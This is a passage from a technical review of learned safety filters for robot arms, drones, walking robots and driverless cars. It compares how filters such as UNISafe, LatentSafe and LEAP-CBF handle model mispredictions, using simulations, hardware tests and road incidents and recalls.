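where $T$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ are the two error rates used to set the cap.

With the settings above, the last term is $17/T$. In the simulated arm experiment, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ was 0.1 and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ was 0.05, so in a run of 100 steps the error exceeds the radius in at most 47% of the steps, with 95% probability. For the real arm, both rates were 0.25, so the bound is 62%, with 75% probability. However long the run, the bounds stay above 30% and 45%.

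The steps outside the radius may also come one after another, just when the robot is in danger. The theorem covers only prediction errors. Even if every error stays inside the radius, the robot can fail because the value function may be wrong about the states within it. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

### A globe, a shelf and a vase

In a simulator, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model was trained on 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 failed. The task policy was a diffusion policy trained on 600 runs.

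One set of tests left the conditions unchanged, so the only errors came from the model's imperfections. In the run Cao and Bansal illustrate, LatentSafe intervened after the vase had tilted too far to recover. The error-based filter intervened earlier, and its worst latent state, when decoded into an image, showed the vase toppling. Over the whole set, the error-based filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others.

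For the other set, the researchers created a mismatch between model and camera by changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or by feeding it images that were two or four steps old. Here the error-based filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold, which triggered the fallback policy and stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal suspect that an arm in contact with objects produces so many different situations that the networks often disagree.

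UNISafe's uncertainty score was too low on the slippery patch and too high on the shelf. Both errors arose because the score measures how poorly the recordings cover an input. On the shelf, the arm met many inputs that were new but harmless.

The error-based filter also left more runs unfinished after the mismatch was introduced. After the fallback policy pulls the arm back, the task policy has to resume from a position it never learned to start from. The test favours this filter because the researchers chose changes that produce steady latent prediction errors, which the filter monitors.

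### A tomato on a dustpan

In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a run failed if the tomato landed outside the bin. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed runs under human control. Cao and Bansal then replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recorded motions in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total. They counted how many failed motions each filter rescued and how many successful ones still succeeded.

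- With motions like those in the training data, all four filters rescued a substantial number.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented hardly any failures. UNISafe and the error-based filter still rescued many.
- When the world model received images that were ten steps old, or about 0.67 seconds, the error-based filter still rescued many. The best of the other three rescued half as many.

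UNISafe flagged a violent jerk because the unfamiliar action changed the input to the ensemble. An old image looks ordinary but no longer matches what the arm is doing. In the run the paper shows in detail, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold although the prediction error was high throughout.

The jerked tomatoes are among the best-documented failures so far. LatentSafe and ACoFi were active on a real robot and used a world model learned from recordings. The motion differed from those recordings, and the tomato missed the bin. The same filters had worked on familiar motions. A jerked tomato may be harder to save than a tipped one, but results from the two other filters show that many of these failures were avoidable. The delayed images also meet the conditions, though the researchers introduced the delay in software, and a working camera system would rarely lag that much.

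The replays don't test whether a filter lets the robot finish its task. A replayed motion doesn't change in response to the filter, so UNISafe could not stall the arm here as it had in the simulation.

### Objections to waiting for an error

The method reacts only after a prediction has failed. It works on the slippery patch because the moving car's speed differs from the prediction in the next image. The cruising car in the earlier braking example would get no such warning on a wet road. If the first prediction error occurs when the vase tips over, measuring it comes too late to help.

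As with UNISafe's threshold, the filter's own interventions can take the robot into situations the calibration runs did not cover. Cao and Bansal point to missing recovery motions. If nobody recorded the arm pulling back from a vase, the cap does not account for such motions, and the model may be least accurate during them.

A wider radius adds caution but doesn't correct the model. The value function and fallback policy are still those for a car at normal speed. In the wall example, the error after one 0.05-second step is 2.5 cm, but the filter has to start turning 40 cm earlier. Whether the wider radius provides enough extra distance depends on how the value function happens to vary around the predicted latent state.

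The error can also stay at zero if the encoder leaves out the quantity that changed, as happened with the block in the maze built by Mootz and colleagues.

The search for the worst state also adds computing time. Each step took about 40 ms on a fast graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the other filters. That fits within the 67 ms available at 15 steps a second, but it would be too slow for a drone that updates its commands 100 times a second.

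### Training the filter against a disturbed model

The alternative is to build the caution in before the robot runs, as Seo and Bajcsy did with the worst-case filter that served fried eggs. During training, an opponent alters the world model's prediction of the next latent state, and the value function becomes

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \min_{f^d \in \mathcal F}\, \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f^d(z,a)}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

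where $\mathcal F$ is the set of altered predictions that the opponent may choose from.

The difficulty is choosing $\mathcal F$. The world model predicts a probability distribution over next states, and Seo and Bajcsy limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the altered one. To set the limit for a simulated car, they found the largest divergence between prediction and observation in each of 1,000 held-out drives and chose the level that 99% of the drives stayed under. A second condition excludes latent states unlike the training data.

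In one test, the car drove at 1 m/s and drifted at up to 0.3 m/s in each direction. Its true safe set is known, so the researchers could count each value function's errors.

| How the value function treats uncertain predictions | Unsafe states judged safe | Safe states judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the average outcome | 34% | 0% |
| Uses the worst of ten sampled outcomes | 2% | 16% |
| Opponent with the calibrated limit | 7% | 2% |
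| Opponent with half that limit | 27% | 0.1% |
| Opponent with twice that limit | 1% | 73% |

A limit that is wrong by a factor of two either misses a quarter of the dangers or blocks most safe states, so the method depends on calibration data that match the conditions in use.

They also replayed 100 successful motions in the simulated block task, each under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounciness. Without a filter, 10 of the motions avoided failure in all 20 combinations. That number rose to 11 with a filter based on average outcomes and to 77 with the opponent-trained filter. The share of runs that completed the task was 33% without a filter and 34% with the opponent-trained filter, so most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs. In a version with fixed physics, where the only uncertainty came from the cameras and the model, one task policy failed in 56% of runs without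 a filter, 39% with the average-outcome filter and 18% with the opponent-trained filter. The opponent-trained filter also raised that policy's success rate from 43% to 81%.

These results don't carry over to a change like the slippery patch. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres a distance $\Delta$ apart, the divergence is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With a divergence limit of 2, the opponent can move the prediction by $2\sigma$, so the more confident the model is, the smaller the errors the filter is trained to handle. If the recorded cars drove at varying speeds and the model's standard deviation is 2 cm, the opponent can shift the predicted position by 4 cm, which covers the 2.5 cm that the patch adds. If all the recorded cars drove at the same speed and the standard deviation is 0.5 cm, the opponent can shift it by only 1 cm.

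Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the search cannot recover outcomes the world model never learned to represent, and they ask for recordings that include failures, rare outcomes and varied physical conditions. They did not test their filter against UNISafe or the error-based filter.

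## Driverless cars that mispredicted other road users

Engineers can measure a car's brakes and steering on a test track until they know them well, apart from surprises such as ice. The car can still collide, because avoiding a collision in traffic also takes a model of what other people will do. With $x^r$ for the state of the car, $x^h$ for the state of another road user and $u$ for the car's action, the dynamics model has two parts:

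$$x^r_{t+1} = f(x^r_t, u_t), \qquad x^h_{t+1} = \hat f^{\,h}(x^h_t, x^r_t).$$

The second part depends on the other person's intentions, which no sensor measures. Suppose a car follows another at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m, and both can brake at 7 m/s². If the leader brakes fully and the follower brakes fully half a second later, they stop 7.5 m apart. If the follower's software keeps predicting for 1.5 seconds that the leader will hold its speed, the follower hits the leader at about 10 m/s, even though the model of its own brakes is exact.

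Driverless cars usually split the work between software that detects and labels objects, software that predicts where they will go, and a planner that chooses a path to avoid them. Companies do not publish these systems as safety filters, and the public record shows only part of how they work. It consists mainly of investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and recall reports that the companies write and file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. So none of the road incidents below can count as a documented failure in the strict sense.

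### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and lit by street lamps.

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, as Smart Cities Dive reported from the investigation. At roughly 40 mph (18 m/s), it was still about 100 m away and needed about 23 m to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict that her path would cross the car's lane, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, explains that each new label reset the tracking. A single detection gives a position but no speed, so the software needs several detections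 of the same object to work out which way it is moving. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and lost her direction, although she had been walking steadily towards the lane. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

About 1.5 seconds before the impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software classified her as stationary and planned to steer around her. Moments later it classified her as a moving bicycle on a collision course, so that plan would no longer work. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in the delay to prevent needless stops from false alarms. Uber had also disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically.

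If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 4 m/s, compared with about 16 m/s if it had started the same braking 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The components that could have overridden the planner were switched off or delayed, so no working filter checked the car's actions. The remaining safeguard was the person in the driver's seat, who was watching a video. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019).

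Uber later told the investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is plausible, but Uber ran the test itself, on a case it already knew. It is also unclear whether missing data contributed to the original fault. Discarding an object's history when its label changes is a design error, and more recordings of people crossing roads would not have fixed it.

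### Three recalls over prediction

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph, as The Robot Report described. Cruise explained the collision in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the car with both sections in view. As it moved into the car's lane, the rear section blocked the car's view of the front one, and then the bus slowed down. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

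The car's sensors could see the rear section of the articulated bus slowing throughout, but the software relied more on its prediction for a part of the bus it could not see. The faulty code was released on 12 January, ten weeks before the collision. Articulated buses had not changed in that time, so this looks more like an ordinary software defect than a model meeting unfamiliar conditions, although the sequence of events needed to trigger it was rare.

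The Waymo case is closer to a distribution shift. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out from the centre turn lane into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind touched it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the relative speeds were low, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup.

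Waymo has not published its prediction software, but a simple example suggests how such a mismatch could cause a collision. Cars normally travel along their long axis. Software that relies on this would predict that a pickup towed at 10 m/s, with its axis 20° off the road's direction, will move about 7 m sideways in two seconds, far enough to clear the lane. But the tow truck pulls the pickup straight ahead, so it stays in the lane.

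Every car in a fleet runs the same software and makes the same mistake, and the second collision happened before the first car's experience could help the second car. The laboratory tests could not show this because they involved one robot at a time.

In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, a passenger car crept out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software predicted that the car would continue forward. The car instead stopped to let it pass, so the evasive manoeuvre was based on a wrong prediction.

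Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that, in simulation, the fault led to a collision only above 40 mph. Within two days of the crash, it returned its driverless cars to service in areas with lower speed limits. The threshold probably exists because a slower car has time to correct a wrong prediction. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 17 m to stop from 35 mph and 29 m from 45 mph.

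The table gives the companies' own wording of each fault.

| Company | Vehicles recalled | Description of the fault | Software updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 300 | "could inaccurately predict the movement of 'articulated' vehicles" | 25 March 2023 |
| Waymo | 444 | "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle" | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| Zoox | 270 | "may make an inaccurately confident prediction" | 16 and 17 April 2025 |

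In each case the company had updated every affected car before it filed the recall, but none of the three filings explains what the update changed. Waymo might have added towed vehicles to its training data, written a rule for them or widened the margin around any vehicle at an odd angle. These possible fixes would perform very differently the next time a car encountered, for example, a jackknifed trailer.

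A software update can also fail to fix the fault it targets. In 2025 Waymo recalled its fleet for an update because cars had driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The cars had failed to obey a stop signal, not to predict another vehicle, but regulators have to judge repairs to prediction software on the same kind of evidence.

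### The recalls of 2026

Most of the driverless-car recalls filed between May and August 2026 concern conditions that the software failed to recognise or handled badly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox reported that its software might not respond to heavy smoke near an emergency.

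Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reported that Waymo also recalled 3,871 cars because they could drive into closed freeway construction zones. One of the two causes Waymo gave in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) was that the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. A filter can fail in the same way if its failure set leaves out a danger, because an action that avoids a danger in the set may lead into the one left out.

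The recall closest to a prediction fault came from Avride, which was testing automated cars in Texas with an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) announced an investigation into 16 crashes, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos showed the cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for vehicles that entered the lane ahead. NHTSA wrote that this behavior might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness."

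Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company attributed the fault to software that might "execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", which resembles Zoox's phrase from the year before. Avride does not name prediction as the cause. A car that merges into another vehicle may have mispredicted that vehicle's motion, failed to detect it, or accepted too small a gap.

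Avride described its remedy more specifically than the other companies did. The new software restricts sideways manoeuvres and the choice of target lane, and it blocks a lane change when it identifies a possible conflict with other traffic. This works much like a safety filter, since it checks the planner's proposals and can block them. The check still depends on identifying the conflict, so a wrong prediction could make both the plan and the check fail. Avride also began adding a collision warning, because the earlier software had often left the operator little time to take over.

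### A drone that turned towards a walking robot

Unlike the road incidents, controlled experiments can use a known filter and a known gap between its model and the other party's behaviour. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) tested several filters on a Unitree Go2, the walking robot from the tugging tests. The Go2 had 30 seconds to pass four waypoints while a small Crazyflie drone flew around it. The drone always kept the same heading and speed during training in simulation, but in the real test it turned towards the Go2 at random moments.

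In the encounter that So and colleagues show in detail, the drone turned into the path of the Go2, which was running a learned reachability filter, and the two collided. The cause is clearer here than in the road cases because the researchers knew exactly what the filter's training had assumed. But they wrote the drone's motion model by hand, so this case does not meet the strict definition either. They also show no matching run in which the real drone flew straight, so errors in the learned value function could have contributed to the collision.

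The reachability filter's score is the smallest distance its model predicts between the two robots. Suppose one drone is about to pass the Go2 at a distance of half a metre, and another has just passed it at the same distance and is flying away. Both score 0.5 m, even though a slight turn by the first drone would cause a collision, while the second would have to turn around to hit the Go2.

The filter that So and colleagues propose, also called LEAP-CBF, scores a state by how much effort it would take to cause a collision:

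$$J(x) = \min_{d} \int_0^T \ell(d_t)\, dt,$$

where $d$ is the disturbance, here the drone's departure from its modelled path, $\ell$ is the effort it costs per second, and $T$ is the time of the collision. The minimum is over all disturbances that lead to a collision while the fallback policy is in control. When $J$ falls to a threshold $D$, the fallback policy takes over. The drone about to pass now gets a much lower score than the one flying away. In the encounter in which the Go2 collided under the reachability filter, it avoided the drone under this one. LEAP-CBF also had the best results over the whole hardware test, followed by a filter that So and colleagues had trained against a worst-case opponent with limited strength.

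### Assuming the worst about everyone

It is unworkable in traffic to stop predicting and prepare for anything that other road users are physically able to do, though this is the most cautious response to wrong predictions. A pedestrian 2 m from a car's lane can step into it within a second by moving at 2 m/s. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within a second only if it is driving at 7 m/s (25 km/h) or less, so it would have to slow to that speed for every person near the kerb. Oncoming traffic is worse, because a car could swerve across the centre line and hit even a stationary vehicle. A filter that accounts for this leaves the car no safe action on any two-way road.

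People hidden from view are even harder to predict. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and the incident is under investigation. A prediction module cannot forecast a child's path until the child appears, so preventing every such collision would require driving as if there were a child behind each parked car.

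Excessive caution can also cause collisions. In April 2024, two Zoox test cars braked unnecessarily hard, one for a cyclist alongside it and the other because its software wrongly predicted a collision. A motorcycle hit each car from behind, according to the chronology Zoox filed with NHTSA. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) describes the resulting recall. A safety filter's switching rule treats the fallback policy as safe, but braking in traffic is safe only if the filter also correctly predicts what the vehicle behind will do.

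An intermediate approach is to assume an opponent of limited strength, but the designer must then choose the limit. So et al. measured the effect of this choice in a simulated crowd. A robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cover 12 m among five people who walked at 0.9 m/s, and an opponent could briefly push any of them towards the robot. The filter trained against the worst case did not prevent enough collisions when the limit was small, and it often kept the robot from reaching the finish when the limit was large.

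Part of the problem is that the worst-case filter assumes a limit on the strength of a person's unexpected acceleration but not on its duration. If it must allow for an acceleration of 2 m/s² towards the robot, it must do so at every moment, and after three seconds the person could be 9 m from the expected position. LEAP-CBF instead assumes a limit on total effort, measured as acceleration multiplied by time. With a budget of 1 m/s, the person could be at most 3 m from the expected position after three seconds. The same budget covers a sudden lunge at 5 m/s² that lasts 0.2 seconds, which the 2 m/s² limit does not allow for. In the crowd, LEAP-CBF gave a better combination of safety and completed crossings than the worst-case filter did at any limit tested.

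The engineer has to choose a budget instead of a limit, and a budget that is too small has the same effect as a wrong prediction. In the switching version of the filter, only the effort spent since the score last fell to the threshold counts against the budget, so a long drive does not by itself use it up. So and colleagues prove that the system is safe within the budget if $J$ is exact, but they approximate $J$ with a neural network and say that the guarantee does not automatically carry over.

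### Trusting the prediction less when it fails

Another way to narrow the worst case is to measure how well a person's behaviour fits the model. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) did this for a drone flying near pedestrians, in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. They model a person as someone who usually, though not always, takes the action that best serves a goal. The probability of action $u$ in state $x$ is

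$$P(u \mid x, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

where $Q$ scores how well the action serves the assumed goal and $\beta$ expresses confidence in the model. If $\beta$ is large, the person almost always takes the best-scoring action. If it is zero, all actions are equally likely.

The robot starts with a probability for each of several values of $\beta$ and updates these with Bayes' rule whenever the person moves. Suppose a pedestrian can go straight, which scores 0, or turn left or right, which each score −1. With $\beta = 3$, the model gives going straight a probability of 91% and each turn 4.5%. With $\beta = 0.2$, it gives going straight 38% and each turn 31%. If the robot first considers the two values equally likely, it predicts a left turn with a probability of 18%. After the pedestrian has turned left twice, the probability of $\beta = 3$ drops to 2%,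 and the robot predicts another left turn with a probability of 30%. The planner accepts only paths whose collision probability stays below a chosen limit, so the wider spread of predicted moves makes the robot keep more distance from the pedestrian.

In one example, a person walked around an obstacle the robot did not know about. With $\beta$ fixed at a high value, the robot held its course and came dangerously close to the person. With $\beta$ fixed at a low value, it made a long detour. When it estimated $\beta$ from the person's movements, it made a small detour.

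Losing confidence makes the robot's prediction less specific, as a wider radius does in the filter of Cao and Bansal, but gives the robot no new information about the obstacle. The prediction still covers only the actions in the model, so a pedestrian who starts running faster than the model allows falls outside it at any $\beta$.

*A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) relies on the model even less, using it only to exclude actions with a very low predicted probability. The robot then guards against the worst of the remaining actions, so it is at risk if a person takes an excluded one. With a cut-off of 5% and $\beta$ fixed at 3, the model would exclude the left turn that the pedestrian makes in the example.

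Basing confidence on past behaviour would have helped more in some of the road incidents than in others. In Tempe the software kept erasing the pedestrian's history, and it would have erased any record of failed predictions too, unless the engineers had stored that record separately. The driver in Las Vegas may have given little sign of stopping until the car stopped, by which time a robotaxi at more than 40 mph had little room left. The pickup in Phoenix was the easiest case because it kept travelling at the same odd angle, so each new position would have contradicted a prediction that it was about to leave the lane.

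## What the failures share, where they differ and what each repair costs

The table lists the main cases so far in which conditions changed. It leaves out failures under unchanged conditions, such as the walking robot that jumped a gap and then fell. The "shift" column shows whether the robot met new states or actions, the same action had a new effect (dynamics), or the sensor input changed. In the last column, "strict" means the case meets all four conditions for a documented failure, and "near-strict" means one of them is in doubt.

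| Case | Basis of the model | What changed | Shift | Warning before the violation | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone near the floor | Ten seconds of flight | Faster flight at low height | States | Yes, from measured motion | Retreat, then a bound from more data | Learned bound, no violation |
| Drone and fan | Thrust readings, hand-set bound | A fan came on | Dynamics | Yes, from measured motion | Retreat from the airflow | Real crash, hand-set bound |
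| Drone with a swinging weight | Engineers' equations | A weight hung from a rope | Dynamics | Not reported | Adaptive filter | Real violation, hand-written model |
| Robotarium robots | Engineers' equations | Wheels slipped, messages got lost | Dynamics | Not reported | Fixed margin, later a learned one | Real violations, hand-written model |
| Car in a corridor | Tyre equations for a friction of 0.92 | Friction of 0.6 or 0.4 | Dynamics | Not tested | Friction as an input to the filter | Simulation |
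| Small car on mud | Drives on dry ground | Mud on the track and the car | Dynamics | No filter | Retraining during the drive | Prediction errors only |
| Quadruped on an oily tarp, Agile But Safe | Simulator | Very low friction | Dynamics | Too late | Adaptive filter | Real collisions, simulator-trained |
| Quadruped on the tarp, adaptive filter | Simulated scenes, last seconds of motion | Very low friction | Dynamics | Delayed | None tested | Near-strict |
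| Arm with a bag of M&Ms | 1,300 recordings with Skittles | Stiffness, weight and print of the bag | Dynamics, sensors | In one test | None tested | Strict |
| Arm at the Jenga tower | 720 recordings | Motions probably unlike the recorded collapses | States, actions | Available from ensemble disagreement | Avoid uncertain predictions | Near-strict |
| Arm and stacked blocks | 3,000 runs of one task policy | A different task policy | States, actions | Available from disagreement | Avoid uncertain predictions | Simulation |
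| Car on a fast patch | 1,500 drives at normal speed | Speed 1.5 times higher | Dynamics | Available from prediction error only | Judge by the worst nearby state | Simulation |
| Arm that jerked a tomato | 500 recordings | A sudden jerk | Actions | Available from both signals | Either signal worked | Strict |
| Arm with delayed images | The same 500 recordings | Images 0.67 s old | Sensors | Available from prediction error only | Judge by the worst nearby state | Strict, delay added in software |
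| Quadruped and a turning drone | Simulated drone that flew straight | The drone turned | Dynamics | Not reported | Limit on the drone's total effort | Real collision, hand-written model |
| Uber car in Tempe | Unpublished | Unclear | Unclear | 1.2 s | Revised software | Road death |
| Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars | Unpublished | Unusual motion of another vehicle | Unclear | Some, in the sensor data | Software update and recall | Road collisions |

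Changed dynamics account for more than half of the table's rows. All three strict cases come from tabletop robot arms, probably because researchers can replay a recorded motion many times and lose only a few sweets or a tomato. Researchers don't repeat car crashes this way to find their cause, so the table can't show which kind of robot fails most often.

### Why a small, bounded error is tolerable

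A barrier-function filter allows an action only if the predicted rate of change of $h$ is at least $-\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is here a constant. Suppose that the true rate can be lower than the prediction by at most $\delta$. Then the filter guarantees only

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \delta.$$

When $h$ has dropped to $-\delta/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ can't fall any further. Before that, the worst case starting from $h_0$ is

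$$h(t) = \left(h_0 + \frac{\delta}{\alpha}\right)e^{-\alpha t} - \frac{\delta}{\alpha}.$$

Let $h$ be a robot's distance from a line it must not cross, with $\delta = 0.2$ m/s and $\alpha = 1$ per second. A robot that starts 1 m from the line can cross it after 1.8 seconds and be 0.14 m past it after 3 seconds, but it never gets more than 0.2 m past. An engineer who knows $\delta$ can move the line 0.2 m toward the robot and keep it out of the forbidden area.

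A larger $\alpha$ also shrinks the intrusion, to 0.05 m at $\alpha = 4$ per second, but it requires harder braking. At 1 m/s, the filter with $\alpha = 1$ starts to slow the robot 1 m from the line and needs a deceleration of 1 m/s². With $\alpha = 4$, it starts 0.25 m from the line and needs 4 m/s².

The limit holds only if the robot can carry out the correction. Taylor and colleagues assume that the real machine can keep safe any set that the model can keep safe, and say that this follows naturally if the machine has the same actuation capability as the model. A drone carrying a parcel or a car on ice has less capability than its model assumes. If the filter commands 8 m/s² of braking and the tyres supply only 4, $h$ keeps falling past $-\delta/\alpha$.

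They also split the error in $\dot h$ into a part that is the same for every command, such as the effect of a steady wind, and a part that is multiplied by the command, such as the effect of a weak motor. A valid $\delta$ has to cover both parts at the strongest command the filter might give, and recordings of gentle driving or hovering provide little information about the error there.

Outside the data, nobody knows $\delta$. If it is 2 m/s, the robot in the example can intrude by 2 m. The intrusion may have no limit if the error grows as the robot moves further in, as the fan's airflow did near the floor. Suppose the error is 0.2 m/s at the line and rises by 1.5 m/s for every metre beyond it. The filter's correction rises by only 1 m/s per metre, so the robot moves further past the line at increasing speed. Widening the margin to cover every possible error can leave no safe set at all,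 as Fisac and colleagues point out.

The size of a prediction error also matters less than how the filter uses the prediction. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that an error causes harm only through a decision that relies on it, so generic prediction accuracy is weak evidence of safety.

### Training on a learned model does more harm than running with one

The bound above concerns a model that predicts $\dot h$ at run time. Many filters also use a learned model earlier, to compute the safety value function and the fallback policy. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle.

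Tayal and colleagues learn the barrier function without a dynamics model, setting each state's value from the next recorded state. A full reachability calculation would use the best next state over all possible actions, and would need a model to predict where unrecorded actions lead. Their method approximates that maximum by penalising underestimates more than overestimates, nine times as much in the setting they recommend. This brings the barrier function close to the best outcome among the recorded actions. When the car drives, a small network fitted to the same recordings predicts $\dot h$.

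The task policy imitated the recorded driving and avoided a collision in only 49% of episodes on its own. With a filter, the results were as follows:

| Use of the learned dynamics model | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| None (true equations at run time) | 99.5% |
| At run time only | 98.3% |
| At run time only, model trained half as long | 97.0% |
| At run time only, model trained a quarter as long | 96.3% |
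| In training and at run time | 94.6% |

The model trained for a quarter of the time had three times the prediction error of the fully trained one, but safety fell by only two percentage points. We would expect this from the bound when errors stay small. Using the better model in training did more damage than using the worst one at run time.

The filter in the last row also learned its barrier function by a different method, which may explain part of the gap. Tayal and colleagues blame actions outside the recordings, which a model-based search can exploit. But the recorded steering commands were drawn at random from the whole permitted range, so few actions were new. Errors that accumulate over repeated predictions seem at least as likely an explanation.

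The experiment involved no distribution shift, and the paper lists broader shifts as future work. A robustness test added random noise of up to 20% of the steering range, and the safe share stayed at about 98%. But noise that averages zero is a mild test, for the same reason that the random speeds in the ACoFi tests were.

### Four candidate causes

If the check and the fallback policy rely on the same model, one error can both delay the intervention and make it fail. The car on the fast patch fits this pattern, since its filter turned too late and its fallback policy had learned to steer a slower car. One of the M&Ms tests fits too, because the filter began to override the motion before anything had spilled, but the sweets still fell out. The colour-only filter for the pan of wax shows the same weakness without a shift, because it intervened but left the pan on the hotplate.

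The drone over the fan does not fit this explanation, because the same fallback policy protected it once the check on the bound triggered in time. Filters that worked also used a shared model, including LatentSafe with the familiar Skittles bag. Sharing a model helps explain why some interventions failed, but something else had to make the model wrong. Repeating a run with only the fallback policy changed would show how much that policy contributed, but none of the experiments in the table appears to have included this test.

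A second feature the failures may share is that the confidence estimate comes from the same data as the model. For the drone with the learned bound, the same ten seconds of flight produced both the estimated disturbance and the interval around it, and the interval was too narrow. Ensemble disagreement stayed low on the fast patch and with the delayed images for a related reason.

The Jenga tower and the jerked tomato count against this explanation. UNISafe's ensemble was trained on the same recordings as its world model, yet it prevented most of the collapses and rescued many of the tomatoes. A confidence estimate trained this way works when the new situation changes the model's inputs, and fails when familiar inputs lead to a new outcome. Seo and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit by assuming that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears during operation, and by warning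 that a transition can count as familiar even when the model predicts it wrongly. In many other rows, including the bag of M&Ms, the filter had no confidence estimate.

Searching for good actions can also favor actions that the model wrongly predicts will go well, as the Jenga section explained. The stacked blocks are the best evidence of this, because LatentSafe made one task policy fail more often. The Jenga collapses are also consistent with it. On the fast patch, however, the model was accurate at the speed it had seen, and the change of speed alone made it optimistic. The fan and the oily tarp also changed the physics, so the model could be wrong even without a search.

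Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When researchers trained LatentSafe's world model for a simulated car only on straight driving and left turns, the filter judged states unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape, because it had not learned that right turns were possible. The bias towards optimism is therefore strong when the model predicts the results of unfamiliar actions, but absent when the search never considers those actions.

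The last candidate, a warning that arrives too late for the fallback policy to work, fits the most rows. On the tarp, the adaptive filter's error estimate lagged behind the change of floor. In the braking example, the warning came only with the braking. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency late and then delayed braking.

This explanation fits so many cases partly because it nearly restates them. If a filter is on and the robot still fails, the warning was missing or late, or the response was wrong. The explanation becomes informative only when someone compares the time available with the time the escape takes. It is informative in the fan case because the drone still had room to climb. In the delayed-image case, the prediction error was high throughout the run, so the information was available early, but three of the four filters did not use it.

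No candidate property fits every row. A weaker pattern holds in the cases with an active filter, where the model's prediction was too favourable and nothing acting on the robot corrected it while a safe action remained. The corridor tests include an exception, where a car also left its lane when the filter assumed too little friction and its prediction was therefore too pessimistic.

### What each repair detects and costs

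The repairs differ most in when they act. The costs in the table come from different robots and tests, so they are only rough sizes and can't be used to rank the repairs.

| Repair | What it detects | When it acts | Cost in blocked safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online validation | Motion that differs from the prediction | After the first errors | Little until an error appears, then the robot avoids the area or leaves tasks unfinished |
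| Adaptation | Changes that recent motion reveals | After a fraction of a second to several seconds | Small if the new model is right; an adaptive filter was active 64% of the time on a normal floor |
| Staying near the data | Unfamiliar states and actions | Before the action | UNISafe overrode 38% of steps, against 7% for LatentSafe |
| Worst-case training | Nothing while the robot runs | Before deployment | 2% of safe states with a calibrated limit, 73% with twice that limit |
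| Independent fallback | Nothing, so it needs a trigger | When the trigger fires | None until then, but the task stops |
| Software recall | Harm that has already happened | Days or weeks later | Unpublished |

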